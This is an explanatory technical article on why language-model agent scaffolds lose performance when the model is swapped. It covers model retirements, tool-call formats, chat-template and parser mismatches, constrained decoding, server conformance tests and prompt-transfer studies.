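# How language-model agent scaffolds degrade when the underlying model is swapped

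## What an agent scaffold is and what a model swap changes

A language-model agent combines a large language model with ordinary software called a scaffold. The scaffold determines what text the model receives, parses the text it produces, and carries out the actions specified in that text. Coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work this way, as do many customer-service and research agents. Developers usually write and adjust a scaffold while testing it with one model. If another model replaces that one and the scaffold is not changed, the agent may perform worse or stop working, even when the new model is more capable.

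Many engineers say "harness" where others say "scaffold", and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the two words as synonyms. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for what the model works from (its instructions, tools and format) and "harness" for the layer that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. The distinction matters little for a model swap because both layers stay in place, so "scaffold" refers to both below.

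### The agent loop

An agent runs in a loop. The scaffold sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final message to the user, which ends the job, or a request for an action. If the model requests an action, the scaffold performs it, adds the result to the prompt as text and queries the model again. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, gives an example in which a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model asks to run the shell command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. Codex runs the command, appends the request and the printed text to the conversation, and sends the conversation back to the model. A single job can involve hundreds of such requests.

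The model only emits text, so what happens to the file depends on how the scaffold parses that text. A tool call is text in an agreed form that the scaffold treats as a request to run a function. The tool schema declares the function's name, its parameters and their types, so that software can check a call against it. Codex's shell tool, for instance, has a required parameter for the command and optional ones for the working directory and a time limit.

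A chat template and a tool-call parser sit between these structured objects and the model. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation explains that a language model only continues a sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments into which software splits text. The chat template converts messages, roles and tool definitions into the kind of token sequence that a particular model was trained on. The tool-call parser finds the tool calls in the model's raw output and converts them into structured requests. With a hosted model, the vendor normally handles both. For example, Codex sends OpenAI's server a structured list of instructions, tools and messages, and the server arranges them into the prompt.

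### The parts of a scaffold

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, divides the scaffold into six parts. An observation interface turns terminal output, web pages or screenshots into input for the model. A context manager chooses what enters the prompt and when, including system instructions, tool descriptions and summaries of earlier work. The control loop schedules steps, retries and stopping. The action interface, which includes schemas and parsers, maps the model's output onto operations such as shell commands and file edits. A store keeps the history, plans and generated files. A verification and governance layer runs tests, enforces permissions and budgets, and rolls back mistakes.

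Any of these parts can contain an assumption about one model. In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran 38 models in a single scaffold they built at Amazon Web Services, but they had to make some exceptions for particular model families. Line numbers in the file viewer helped most models, but xAI's Grok had trouble with the number prefixes and did better without them. An instruction to make 50 or more tool calls led Claude models to spend less time on long reasoning and more on checking their ideas against the environment, but Gemini and Grok often made empty tool calls until they reached the stated number. The team attributes the differences in how models use tools to training, which would explain why a design that seems sensible for one model can work poorly with another.

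### Kinds of swap

In a model swap, a target model replaces the source model, which is the one the developers tuned the scaffold for. How much else changes depends on where the target model comes from.

Moving to a new version from the same vendor can be as simple as editing one line, but it can also take considerably more work. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.5* recommends replacing the model's name, keeping the current reasoning setting for a first pass, and making only the smallest prompt edits that the workflow needs. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists 21 items for an application moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5, though many apply only to applications that use a particular feature. A vendor's own agent may hide some of this work from its users. Codex, for example, comes with separate instructions for individual models, so a user who selects another model also gets a different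 prompt. Outside developers have to build this into their scaffolds themselves.

Switching to another vendor's model also changes the request format. Software can translate between formats, but it leaves the prompts and tool design unchanged, even when they don't suit the new model. For example, Gupta and colleagues found that Grok-4.20 performed poorly with one combined tool for viewing and editing files and better with separate tools that offered identical functions.

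In the third case, the operator replaces a hosted model with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and runs it on their own hardware. The operator also becomes responsible for the chat template, the parser and the server's limits, which the vendor used to handle. The model may also have learned the conventions of a different scaffold. *DCAS* (2026) tested four fine-tuned open models in four scaffolds, and every model lost performance in at least one scaffold outside its training. Such losses may not be universal, since DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its model held up well across eight scaffold configurations, though this is a developer's test of its own product.

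### Retirement of hosted models

Developers swap models to improve price or quality, or because vendors withdraw hosted models on announced dates. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page records a typical withdrawal. The company notified developers on September 30, 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and retired it on November 30, about fourteen months after its release. Requests to a retired model fail, and on Anthropic's own API they return a 404 ("not found") error. Anthropic recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement but does not redirect requests to it. It promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models and emails affected customers on its own API.

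OpenAI gives more notice, at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster shutdown. It announced on June 11, 2026, that GPT-5 and o3 would shut down on December 11. The shutdown date can also depend on who hosts the model. Anthropic removed Claude Sonnet 4 from its interface in June 2026, but the model remained available through Amazon Bedrock, which sets its own schedule.

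A host can also make the swap itself. Databricks, a data-platform company that sells access to other firms' models, sometimes redirects calls when a vendor gives shorter notice than Databricks has promised its customers. According to Databricks' *AI models maintenance policy*, calls to Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from November 19, 2026. Databricks redirects calls only if the replacement has the same price and is backwards compatible, which usually means an incremental version. Backwards compatibility presumably means that requests still work, which doesn't guarantee that the agent performs as well as before.

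Open weights let teams avoid these retirement dates only if they run the model themselves. Databricks also retires open-weight models that it hosts, and set November 19, 2026 as the end date for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in favour of a later build of the same model.

### Ability, fit and the transfer gap

Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 test tasks with its old model and 52 after a swap. These scores alone are not enough to tell whether the new model is weaker, or is at least as capable but held back by prompts and tools that suit the old one.

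To separate them, let A(model, scaffold) be the percentage of a fixed set of tasks that a model completes in a given scaffold. The inherited scaffold is the one that developers tuned to the source model, and the adapted scaffold is a version retuned to the target. The transfer gap is then

transfer gap = A(target, inherited scaffold) − A(target, adapted scaffold)

A negative value is a loss: the points that the target model gives up by running in a scaffold made for another. The comparison that most people can make, the old agent against the new one, measures something else:

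A(target, inherited) − A(source, inherited) = [A(target, adapted) − A(source, inherited)] + transfer gap

The term in square brackets is the difference between the two models when each has a scaffold that suits it. In the example, the observed change is −8. If retuning leaves the new model at 52, the transfer gap is zero and the new model is 8 points worse at these tasks. If retuning brings it to 63, the new model is 3 points better and the transfer gap is −11.

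The same arithmetic applies when the score goes up. A stronger target model might raise the agent's score from 60 to 70 without retuning and to 78 with it. A team that sees the 10-point gain has no reason to look for the other 8. Gupta and colleagues describe an extreme case where a more capable model scores about the same as a less capable one because the scaffold does not fit the better model.

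Leftovers of this sort occur in practice. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Anthropic's engineers added context resets to the scaffold to counter this. When they ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the same scaffold, the tendency was gone and the resets were "dead weight". They don't compare scores with and without the resets, so it is unclear whether keeping them reduced performance.

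The gap is hard to measure accurately. The adapted scaffold is only the best one found so far, so a cursory search will make the gap look too small. Retuning on the same tasks used for scoring makes it look too large. A retuned scaffold may also work better for every model, including the source model, in which case part of the apparent gap has nothing to do with fit. Running the source model in the adapted scaffold would help check this.

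Published benchmark scores seldom let readers separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of the agent benchmark CORE-Bench, points out that a higher leaderboard entry can reflect a better model, a better scaffold or a better match between them, and concludes that model and scaffold effects do not separate cleanly. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 68% with one scaffold and 34% with another. This difference shows how much can depend on the scaffold alone, but it is not a transfer gap as defined above, because one of the scaffolds was a generalist and neither was necessarily a retuned version of the other.

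### Loud and silent failures

Some failures after a swap are loud, meaning that the server rejects a request, the parser raises an error or the program crashes. A silent failure lowers quality without producing an error message.

Anthropic's instructions for moving to Claude Sonnet 5.5 contain plenty of both. Five settings that at least some earlier Claude models accepted now produce a 400 (invalid request) error. They include the sampling parameters that control randomness, "prefills", in which the developer writes the opening words of the model's reply, and forced tool choice, which requires the model to call a tool. An agent that depends on any of them stops at the first such request, and the error message usually names the cause. Self-hosted models can fail just as plainly. In the *DCAS* tests, two models had context lengths that conflicted with a fixed limit in Claude Code, and their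 requests failed there until the researchers found a workaround.

Other changes are harder to notice because the request still returns 200, the code for success. When a conversation moves to Sonnet 5.5 from certain other Claude models, such as Claude Opus 5, the new model cannot read the earlier model's stored reasoning, so the server drops it and continues. Longer notes that the model writes between tool calls now arrive in a different field, so an interface that used to display them no longer does. The same text also uses about 30 percent more tokens than on Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, so an output limit chosen for one of those models holds roughly a quarter less text. The new model's reasoning, which runs by default, has to fit under the same limit.

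Fixing an error can introduce a failure that raises no error. Anthropic's substitute for forced tool choice is to let the model decide whether to call the tool and to state in the prompt when it should. This removes the error, but the model can now answer without calling the tool.

Chat templates are a well-known source of problems for people who host their own models. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023) warned that using a different format from the one used in training usually causes "severe, silent performance degradation". The model still receives readable text and answers it, but less well.

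Scaffold design can affect which kind of failure occurs. Gupta and colleagues give the example of an edit meant to replace one occurrence of a function call when the same text appears in several places. A scaffold that doesn't check for multiple matches changes all of them and reports success. Theirs rejects the ambiguous edit and returns an explanation, so the model can issue a more exact edit. This takes an extra step but keeps the file intact.

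### Maintained products and unattended agents

How much a model swap matters depends on who maintains the agent. A commercial product normally has engineers who read the vendor's notices, try the new model before the deadline and retune the scaffold. The better-prepared teams also keep a regression suite, a stored set of tasks the agent already handles, and rerun it after each change. Anthropic says a regression suite should pass at close to 100%, so that a drop signals that something has broken. It also says that teams with good tests can adopt a new model in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing. Anthropic bases this on its own work and its customers' and gives no figures, but it is plausible that good tests speed up adoption. For a team that has them, the transfer gap is mostly a temporary problem, provided the tests are broad enough to reveal it.

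An agent that keeps running after its developers have moved on has none of this. The retirement email goes to an inbox that nobody reads. On the retirement date, the agent's calls may start to fail, and it stops. Or a host's redirect or a fallback rule in the agent's own configuration supplies another model, and the agent continues in a scaffold that no one has retuned, with whatever transfer gap results. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in an optional field in its list of models, so a program could detect a coming retirement without a person reading the notice. The field doesn't indicate how well a replacement would work in that particular scaffold.

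## Documented tool-calling formats and tests of model servers

A tool call changes format several times between the scaffold's list of tools and the function that runs. Vendors use different formats at almost every step, and each model learns its own vendor's formats in training. Swapping the model can therefore break a call in places that the scaffold's developers never look at, especially when the new model runs on the operator's own server.

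### The path of one tool call

OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models on a format called harmony. Its guide to the format uses a weather agent as an example. A user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and the scaffold provides the function `get_current_weather`, which takes a required location and an optional temperature unit.

The scaffold first sends the server the conversation and the tool schema. Anthropic's *Define tools* puts the parameters in `input_schema` and limits a tool's name to 64 letters, digits, underscores and hyphens. The examples in OpenAI's *Function calling* put the parameters in `parameters`. A scaffold that switches between the two formats without translating the fields should get an explicit error, because the server can check the request before the model runs.

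The chat template then turns the schema into text for the prompt. For gpt-oss, it rewrites the JSON schema as a type definition that resembles TypeScript. Mistakes at this stage are usually silent. *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (2026) documents a failure that depended on a few characters in the prompt. If a request has no system message, this model's template inserts its own tool-use instructions. If there is a system message, the template uses that instead and adds a blank line after it. The model wrote clean tool calls without a system message, but even a single short sentence as the system message led to malformed output when it made several calls. Most scaffolds send a system message, so most would be exposed to this fault.

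Next, the model generates the call. A gpt-oss model writes its reasoning on a channel named `analysis`, then opens a message on the `commentary` channel with `functions.get_current_weather` as the recipient. It writes the arguments as JSON and ends with a marker at which the server stops generating. Another model might write a call in a notation that a person would recognise but the software would not. In *Less Is More* (2026), a study of chatbots for code analysis, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model sometimes put the function's name in a tag instead of writing JSON. Hugging Face's parser rejected those calls, which is partly why the researchers dropped the model from one of their comparisons.

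The tool-call parser searches the output for one particular notation. If it finds nothing, the server commonly treats the output as ordinary text. The request succeeds, but the list of tool calls is empty and the call remains in the message text. A scaffold that treats any reply without a tool call as final will then stop. A user of the LangChain agent library reported this pattern in *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*. Questions that needed a couple of calls worked, but with about five or more, a raw call in harmony format eventually came back as the final answer and ended the run. This is a single report, and the user had not found the cause after weeks of trying.

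Streaming, in which the server sends output in small pieces as the model generates it, introduces its own faults. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that open-source parsers could produce invalid calls when one piece contained more than one token. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of serving faults, lists a silent fault in a proxy (a program that relays requests between scaffold and server) that reset its counter with each piece of a reply. When the model made several calls in parallel, the proxy gave them all the same index, and their arguments merged into one malformed string.

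After a call is parsed, the scaffold can check its arguments against the schema. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* says that without strict mode, Claude might send the text "2" where a tool needs the number 2, or omit a required field. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a set of open models, reports that they supplied `date_of_birth` where a tool required `dob`. Fixing the bug behind this raised the model's accuracy on a standard function-calling test from 74.65% to 76.98% in one evaluation run. When a scaffold validates arguments and finds a bad one, it returns an error to the model, which usually tries again, so the mistake typically adds a step. Ronacher's *Better Models* (2026) describes retries of this kind after newer Claude models included invented fields in file edits. Without validation, the bad argument reaches the function, which may crash or run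 and do the wrong thing.

Validation can't catch a wrong argument that is well formed. If the model calls a weather function with San Jose by mistake, the function runs normally and returns the weather for San Jose.

After running the function, the scaffold adds its output to the conversation and queries the model again. In the harmony format, the function's name replaces the role in the result message, and the conversation must also include the reasoning that led to the call. Errors in this step do not appear until the model's next reply. Swapping models mid-job is particularly awkward because the conversation already contains calls and results in the old model's format.

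### Conventions by model family

For hosted models, vendors document the structured reply their servers return, which may differ considerably from the text the model wrote. OpenAI documents the underlying text for gpt-oss because other people run that model. Anthropic does not document the underlying text for Claude. Ronacher reconstructs Claude's format from markers that have leaked into its output, but he isn't entirely sure it is right.

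The table combines these sources with AWS's *Anthropic Claude tool use* and, for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. vLLM is an open-source program for serving models on one's own hardware. Kimi engineers helped with the work behind the vLLM article.

| Model | Where the call appears | How the arguments are written |
|---|---|---|
| GPT models, through OpenAI's Chat Completions interface | In a `tool_calls` list attached to the reply | As a JSON string that the application decodes |
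| gpt-oss | In a message on the `commentary` channel, with the function's name in the header | As JSON in the body of the message |
| Claude | In the reply's content, with the stop reason `tool_use` | In the raw text, apparently, simple strings stand as they are and nested values become JSON |
| Kimi K2 | In a marked section after the reply's text | After a marker that opens the arguments |

The weather call would look roughly like this in the raw output of gpt-oss and of Kimi K2, with words in parentheses standing in for the special markers:

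```
gpt-oss
(channel) commentary to=functions.get_current_weather
(data type) json (body) {"location":"San Francisco"} (call)

Kimi K2
(tool calls begin) (call begin) functions.get_current_weather:0
(arguments begin) {"location":"San Francisco"} (call ends) (tool calls end)
```

Both calls have the same function and arguments, but a parser that looks for one set of markers will not detect a call that uses the other. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss does not work correctly without the harmony format.

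Nested arguments make the difference larger. If Ronacher's reconstruction is right, a Claude model can pass a single piece of text to a tool almost verbatim, but to pass a list of objects it has to write JSON inside the parameter and escape every line break and quotation mark in the text. A schema with nested lists might therefore be harder for Claude than a flat one, though it is harmless for a model that writes all its arguments as JSON.

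Role names also differ. Most scaffolds put the developer's instructions in a system message, but Harmony puts them in a `developer` message with the function definitions and keeps the `system` message for the date, the reasoning effort and the list of channels. When instructions conflict, gpt-oss ranks system above developer, followed by user, assistant and tool. A good chat template handles these differences so that the scaffold doesn't have to. However, in *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user compared the template shipped with gpt-oss-120b against the published format and reported several differences, mostly around tool calling.

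Kimi K2 identifies each tool call by the function's name and a number, as in `functions.get_current_weather:0`, and can put several calls in one marked section. In harmony, the format gpt-oss uses, the marker that ends a call also stops generation, so the model makes one call at a time and the result message needs only the function's name. A scaffold that relies on parallel calls for speed might still work with gpt-oss but take more steps.

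Call identifiers can cause tool calls to fail. According to vLLM's account, Kimi K2 may imitate identifiers such as `search:0` if the conversation includes calls from another system that used them. vLLM's parser looked for the function's name after a full stop, so `search:2` caused an internal error and the parser discarded an otherwise valid call. Moonshot's own service avoids the problem by renaming all the old identifiers before passing the conversation to the model. An operator who moves a running agent to a self-hosted Kimi model has to add this renaming step.

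For models that reason before they act, the scaffold may also have to send earlier reasoning back. For gpt-oss models, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that if the last message was a tool call, the next prompt must include all the reasoning since the last final answer. After a new final answer, the scaffold should drop the reasoning but can keep the function calls. OpenAI has published no official field for raw reasoning in Chat Completions, an interface that many other vendors and servers imitate. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* notes that servers use either `reasoning` or `reasoning_content`, and recommends `reasoning`. If the scaffold sends one and the server reads only the other, the model probably loses its reasoning between calls without an error message.

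Kimi's thinking models have a similar requirement. Moonshot's API now checks that the scaffold has sent the reasoning back, so leaving it out presumably causes a visible error there. Other hosts of the same weights may not check.

Models in the same family can use different tool-calling formats. GLM, a series of Chinese open-weight models, changed its format between releases. *IntentKV* (2026) reports that the `glm45` parser in SGLang, another serving program, produced garbage when used with the older GLM-4-9B-Chat. The researchers estimated that a fix would take 100 to 150 lines of code, plus changes to the chat template, and did not make one.

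Developers can also train a model to handle several tool-calling formats. The K2-Horizon team trained on nine combinations of formats, with tool definitions in JSON, XML or Markdown and calls in JSON, XML or XML with types. They wanted the model to learn what a tool does independently of any one syntax. If this works, the model should lose less performance in a scaffold built for another model, though the server still needs a parser for whichever notation the template specifies.

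### Constrained decoding and strict schemas

Some of these failures have a technical remedy. With constrained decoding, the software that picks each token blocks those that would violate a grammar or schema. Let p(t) be the probability that the model assigns to a token t, and let A be the set of tokens that the grammar allows at that point. The sampler draws from

p′(t) = p(t) / P(A) if t is in A, and p′(t) = 0 otherwise

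where P(A) is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose the model puts 90% of its probability on starting an undeclared field and 10% on closing the object. If closing the object is the only legal continuation, the sampler closes it every time.

Hosted vendors offer this as a strict mode. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* says that setting `strict: true` on a tool definition guarantees that Claude's inputs will match the tool's schema, but the guarantee covers only a subset of JSON Schema. Ronacher adds that Anthropic limits how complex the tool definitions can be and that requests over the limit fail. He suspects this is why Claude Code does not use strict mode. OpenAI also has a strict setting. According to APIYI's *Function calling*, a guide from a company that resells access to the models, the schema must forbid undeclared fields and list every field as required, so a developer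 has to express an optional field in another way. A scaffold with large or loosely written schemas may therefore need editing before it can use strict mode.

With gpt-oss, putting a schema in the prompt influences the model's output but does not guarantee a match, so OpenAI tells operators to construct their own grammar and enforce it during sampling. The Harmony format helps a little because the model writes a message header indicating that JSON will follow, and the server can switch the grammar on at that point.

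*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) scored tool calls separately on whether their format was valid and whether they matched the expected function and arguments. For Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, enforcing the schema raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls rose only from 52% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema did not change how many were correct.

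Enforcement can help more when the schema rules out the model's mistake. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) gave 100 programming problems to Llama-3.1-8B, along with one tool that ran tests on its code. On 22 of the problems, the model tried to call the function it was supposed to write. Strict mode eliminated these calls and raised the number of problems solved from 44 to 61. Because only one tool was declared, blocking undeclared names left the model with the right one. An agent with 20 tools would probably gain less, since the model could still choose the wrong tool.

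Constrained decoding can also fail in ways that ordinary sampling does not. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, used it to make nine small models produce a tool call, and every model produced a valid one in all 8 trials. When they applied the same constraint at each step of a complete job, the weaker models never finished, because the grammar left them no way to stop calling tools. One reached 869 turns before the researchers cut it off. An agent like this could run up a large bill without doing anything useful, even though its calls are correctly formatted.

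*Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) studied how constraints on a model's output suppress its tool calls, and in one test condition found no calls in more than 200 queries. The researchers checked both the structured reply and the raw text, so a mismatched parser does not explain the result. One plausible reason is that a grammar written for the final answer forbids the markers that open a tool call.

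### Moving to self-hosted open weights

When operators run a model on their own hardware, a serving program such as vLLM applies the template, runs the parser and may offer constrained decoding, but its default settings may not suit the model.

Tang and Zheng sent the same request with a list of tools to four serving programs and recorded what came back.

| Model | Ollama | llama.cpp | vLLM | SGLang |
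|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | Call as plain text | Call as plain text | Error | Call as plain text |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Structured call | Structured call | Not tested | Not tested |
| Phi-3-mini | Error | Plain text | Error | Plain text |
| Gemma-3-270m | Error | Plain text | Not tested | Not tested |

Ollama reads a setting in each model's template and rejects a request with tools if the template does not declare support for them. llama.cpp ran the same files without an error. With its default settings, vLLM rejected requests with tools for both models tested, and its error message names the two launch options that the operator has to set. With those options set and a common parser selected, vLLM accepted the requests but returned no structured calls, because the Qwen model had put its JSON in a block that the parser did not read and Phi-3 had written prose.

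Ollama returns an explicit error, but the scaffold in this study hid it. The scaffold retried, gave up, and logged a generic sentence about failing to get a response as though the model had written it. Anyone who later counted tool calls in the log would have concluded that Phi-3 and Gemma-3 never used tools, although neither model had run.

The study also compared ways of describing tools to a model. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an average of 59% of turns in each run contained a valid call when the scaffold used only the official field for tools, and 89% did when the scaffold also listed the tools and explained the call format in the prompt. For Llama-3.2, the same addition raised the figure from 60% to 82%, but the prompt instructions without the official field lowered it to 44%. These are averages over eight runs and the uncertainty is large, but they suggest that the way a scaffold describes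 tools can suit one model and not another, even when both have a working server. All the local models are small and several are old, so current agent models may behave better.

Wang and Sang tested the template and parser more closely, using Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on vLLM. Their baseline used a parser for the Hermes notation, following the published advice for the Qwen2.5 family, and the model scored 0.00 on a set of simple function-calling problems. When they switched to a template and parser made for the Coder models, and kept the weights, problems and sampling settings the same, it scored 0.96.

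They then replaced the template and the parser, separately and together, on 200 problems. Either replacement alone recovered no calls, but both together recovered 196. Someone debugging such a failure could therefore try one correct repair and see no improvement. In the baseline, 166 of the 200 replies contained a recognisable call in JSON, but the model had left out the tags that the parser searches for. The server reported no errors. The parser worked as designed. When the researchers replayed 4,254 of the models' first replies, they found no case where it should have accepted a call and didn't.

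A better model can lose more calls to a mismatch. On 100 coding problems, the server missed 0 calls from the 1.5-billion-parameter Coder model, 21 from the 7-billion model and 80 from the 32-billion model, because the larger models wrote more calls. It parsed no calls from any of the three. Under the same settings, it parsed 63 calls from the general-purpose Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 88 from the one with 32 billion. Replacing a general-purpose model with its Coder counterpart could therefore turn a working agent into one that never uses a tool, even if nothing else changes.

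The effect on task completion is less certain. In a simulated retail-support test with 115 tasks, repairing the template and parser raised the number of tool calls from 0 to 636, but the number of tasks solved rose only from 7 to 10, which could be chance. The 7-billion-parameter model apparently does poorly on these tasks even with working tools, so the broken parser could not have lowered its score by much.

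Both studies show that some combinations of model, template and parser are incompatible, but neither measures how often working agents fail after a swap. Wang and Sang investigated a mismatch that a vLLM user had already reported, while Tang and Zheng tested default settings that a careful operator would change. A single test request is enough to reveal a model that never calls a tool, so partial failures, in which most calls get through, seem more likely to persist into regular use.

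### Conformance tests for servers

Moonshot AI built a test for such partial failures. Several companies host its open-weight Kimi models, and the same weights performed better on some hosts than on others. The tool-calling test, described in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, sends a fixed set of conversations with tool definitions to another company's server and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's API. It checks whether the model calls a tool in the same cases and whether the arguments match the schema.

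vLLM's article reports what happened when an engineer ran an early edition of this test on vLLM 0.11.0. Moonshot's API had answered 4,000 requests with 1,286 tool calls and no schema errors. On vLLM, the same model produced 248 calls, of which 218 were valid.

The engineer traced most of the loss to the chat template. Kimi's template has an option that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's reply. As a security measure, vLLM passes only the options that a template's code explicitly declares. Kimi's code accepted this option without declaring it, so vLLM dropped it without an error and the prompt ended after the user's message. The model then continued the conversation as plain text and often made no tool call. The engineer found this by building the prompt by hand and sending it to a simpler interface, where most of the failures disappeared.

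A smaller fault occurred when an earlier turn consisted only of a tool call, so its text was an empty string. vLLM converted the empty string into a list, and the template printed the list into the prompt as program code. The third cause was the parser's strict reading of call identifiers. The first two faults made this problem worse because a malformed history led the model to write irregular identifiers more often.

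Kimi's developers corrected the template, and a second run produced 1,325 attempted calls. According to the article's results table, 1,007 were valid and 318 failed validation (the text gives 971 and 316). The model now called tools in mostly the same cases as on the official API, with a precision of 82% and a recall of 85%. Some disagreement is normal because the model samples its output at random, and even two of Moonshot's own endpoints produced different totals, 1,286 and 1,301 calls.

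Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that appeared earlier in the conversation but not in the current request. Moonshot's API prevents these with the Enforcer, a component that uses constrained decoding to allow only the declared tools. vLLM had no equivalent at the time. A developer who had used Kimi only through Moonshot's API would have had no reason to know that the Enforcer existed, or to write checks for undeclared tools. In the same run, 99.9% of requests completed successfully but about a quarter of the tool calls were invalid, so a monitor that counted only failed requests would have missed the problem.

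These figures describe one model on an old version of one program. Wang and Sang's tests ran on vLLM 0.27.1, and Kimi's developers have fixed the template faults. The figures are most useful as an example of how much a server can lose before anyone investigates.

The latest edition, which Moonshot AI introduced with Kimi K2.6 in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, covers more than tool calls. It first checks that the server enforces the right sampling settings, because misuse of those settings explained a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores users had reported. It then tests image input, long mathematical answers, tool calls and full coding jobs, though Moonshot has not released the coding test. The long answers are meant to catch damage from compressed weights and faulty memory handling, which short tests miss. A complete run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

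Moonshot says it tested various providers and found widespread differences between its own API and theirs. However, its announcement gives scores only for its own API and no error rates for other hosts. Moonshot competes with those hosts to sell access to its models, so an independent count of errors would be more convincing. The causes given in the vLLM article are easier to trust because the engineer shows the faulty prompts and the fixes.

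OpenAI publishes a lighter test for gpt-oss. The script in *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* sends requests that should lead to tool calls, then checks the form of the reply and whether the model chose the right tool. A good server should produce no invalid requests and score over 90% on both pass@k (at least one of k attempts succeeds) and pass^k (all k succeed). Pass^k matters more for agents, since a job with many calls needs nearly all of them to work. OpenAI calls this a smoke test and recommends also running longer benchmarks to check that the model's answers are as good as expected.

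All of these tests use the vendor's own prompts and tools, so a server can pass them and still run an agent poorly if the agent's instructions or tool design suit another model. They are most useful for ruling out the server as the cause of a failure before anyone rewrites a scaffold. Wang and Sang provide a 98-line script for a quick version of this check. It sends a request that should produce a tool call, checks the returned name and arguments, and then repeats the request with a setting that forces a call. If only the forced call works, the server can at least return structured calls, and the operator can look next at the template, the parser or the model itself.

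## Experiments that carry a tuned prompt to another model

Even when the server returns valid tool calls, an agent can do worse after a swap because its prompt suits the old model. Researchers test for this by tuning a prompt on one model and running it unchanged on another. Most of these experiments use single questions or short coding problems, where the prompt is nearly the whole scaffold. This isolates the effect of the prompt, but such short tasks poorly represent the work of an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

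### Early findings on prompt formats

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues changed the separators, spacing and capital letters in prompts while keeping the meaning the same. Accuracy varied by up to 76 points across formats (cited in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026, *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*). They also found that a format's score on one model only weakly predicted its score on another. Voronov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 about the templates that present worked examples to a model. A developer who found the best format for one model therefore had little reason to expect it to be the best for another.

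Those experiments used older models, and the scoring software probably caused part of the effect. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also cite Hua and colleagues (2025), who traced much of the reported sensitivity to crude methods of extracting answers from the models' text. When a language model judged the answers instead, the model rankings became consistent across templates. This is less reassuring for agents because a scaffold usually relies on a parser too, and the agent can fail if the parser can't read a correct answer.

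### PromptBridge's measurements

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, measured the loss directly. They searched for the best prompt for each of several models, gave each prompt to the other models, and calculated

gap(s → t) = A(t, p_s) − A(t, p_t)

where A(t, p) is the score of target model t with prompt p, and p_s and p_t are the best prompts for the source and the target. This is the transfer gap defined earlier, applied to the prompt alone.

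The main figures come from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Llama-3.1-70B scored 68.70% with GPT-5's best prompt and 79.47% with its own, a gap of 10.77 points. In the other direction, GPT-5 scored 96.95% with Llama's prompt and 99.39% with its own, a gap of only 2.44 points, or about four problems. Moving GPT-4o's prompt to OpenAI's o3 would have looked like a small improvement, from 91.10% to 92.27%, but o3 scored 98.37% with its own prompt.

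Gaps also appeared between models of different sizes in the same family, such as Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B. On xCodeEval, a harder programming benchmark, some of these transfers lost 50–70% of the target's score. These losses are relative, and small models score low on this benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B solved only 6.60% of the problems with GPT-4o's prompt, so a large relative loss for a small model may be only a few percentage points.

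The HumanEval gaps may partly measure the benefit of tuning. Llama's reported score is 68.70% with GPT-5's best prompt, with GPT-4o's prompt, and with the default, untuned prompt. Three different prompts would be unlikely to produce scores that match to two decimal places. For o3, Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4o's prompt can also count as the default. If the transferred prompts were really defaults, these comparisons show how much each model gains from tuning, but provide little evidence about the harm of tuning for another model. The search for each model's best prompt also used 50 calibration questions, apparently from the same 164 problems, which would make the gap look larger.

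### How PromptBridge adapts a prompt

The paper's repair method, also called PromptBridge, is meant to save developers from retuning every prompt whenever they change models. It needs no access to either model's weights.

The first stage is a search on 54 practice coding tasks, run separately for the source and target models. For each task, the model answers sample questions with the current prompt, and the software scores the answers. Performance counts for 80% of the score and is measured on the practice tasks by similarity to a reference answer. The other 20% is a "behavioral" check that the code parses, defines the required function and avoids risky operations. GPT-5 then reads the results and rewrites the prompt. The software keeps three separate pools of prompts and occasionally copies the best ones between them, so the search doesn't settle too early on one style.

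In the second stage, GPT-5 reads the resulting pairs of prompts and summarises how the target's prompts differ from the source's. This summary is the learned mapping. It is ordinary text, so a person can read and check it.

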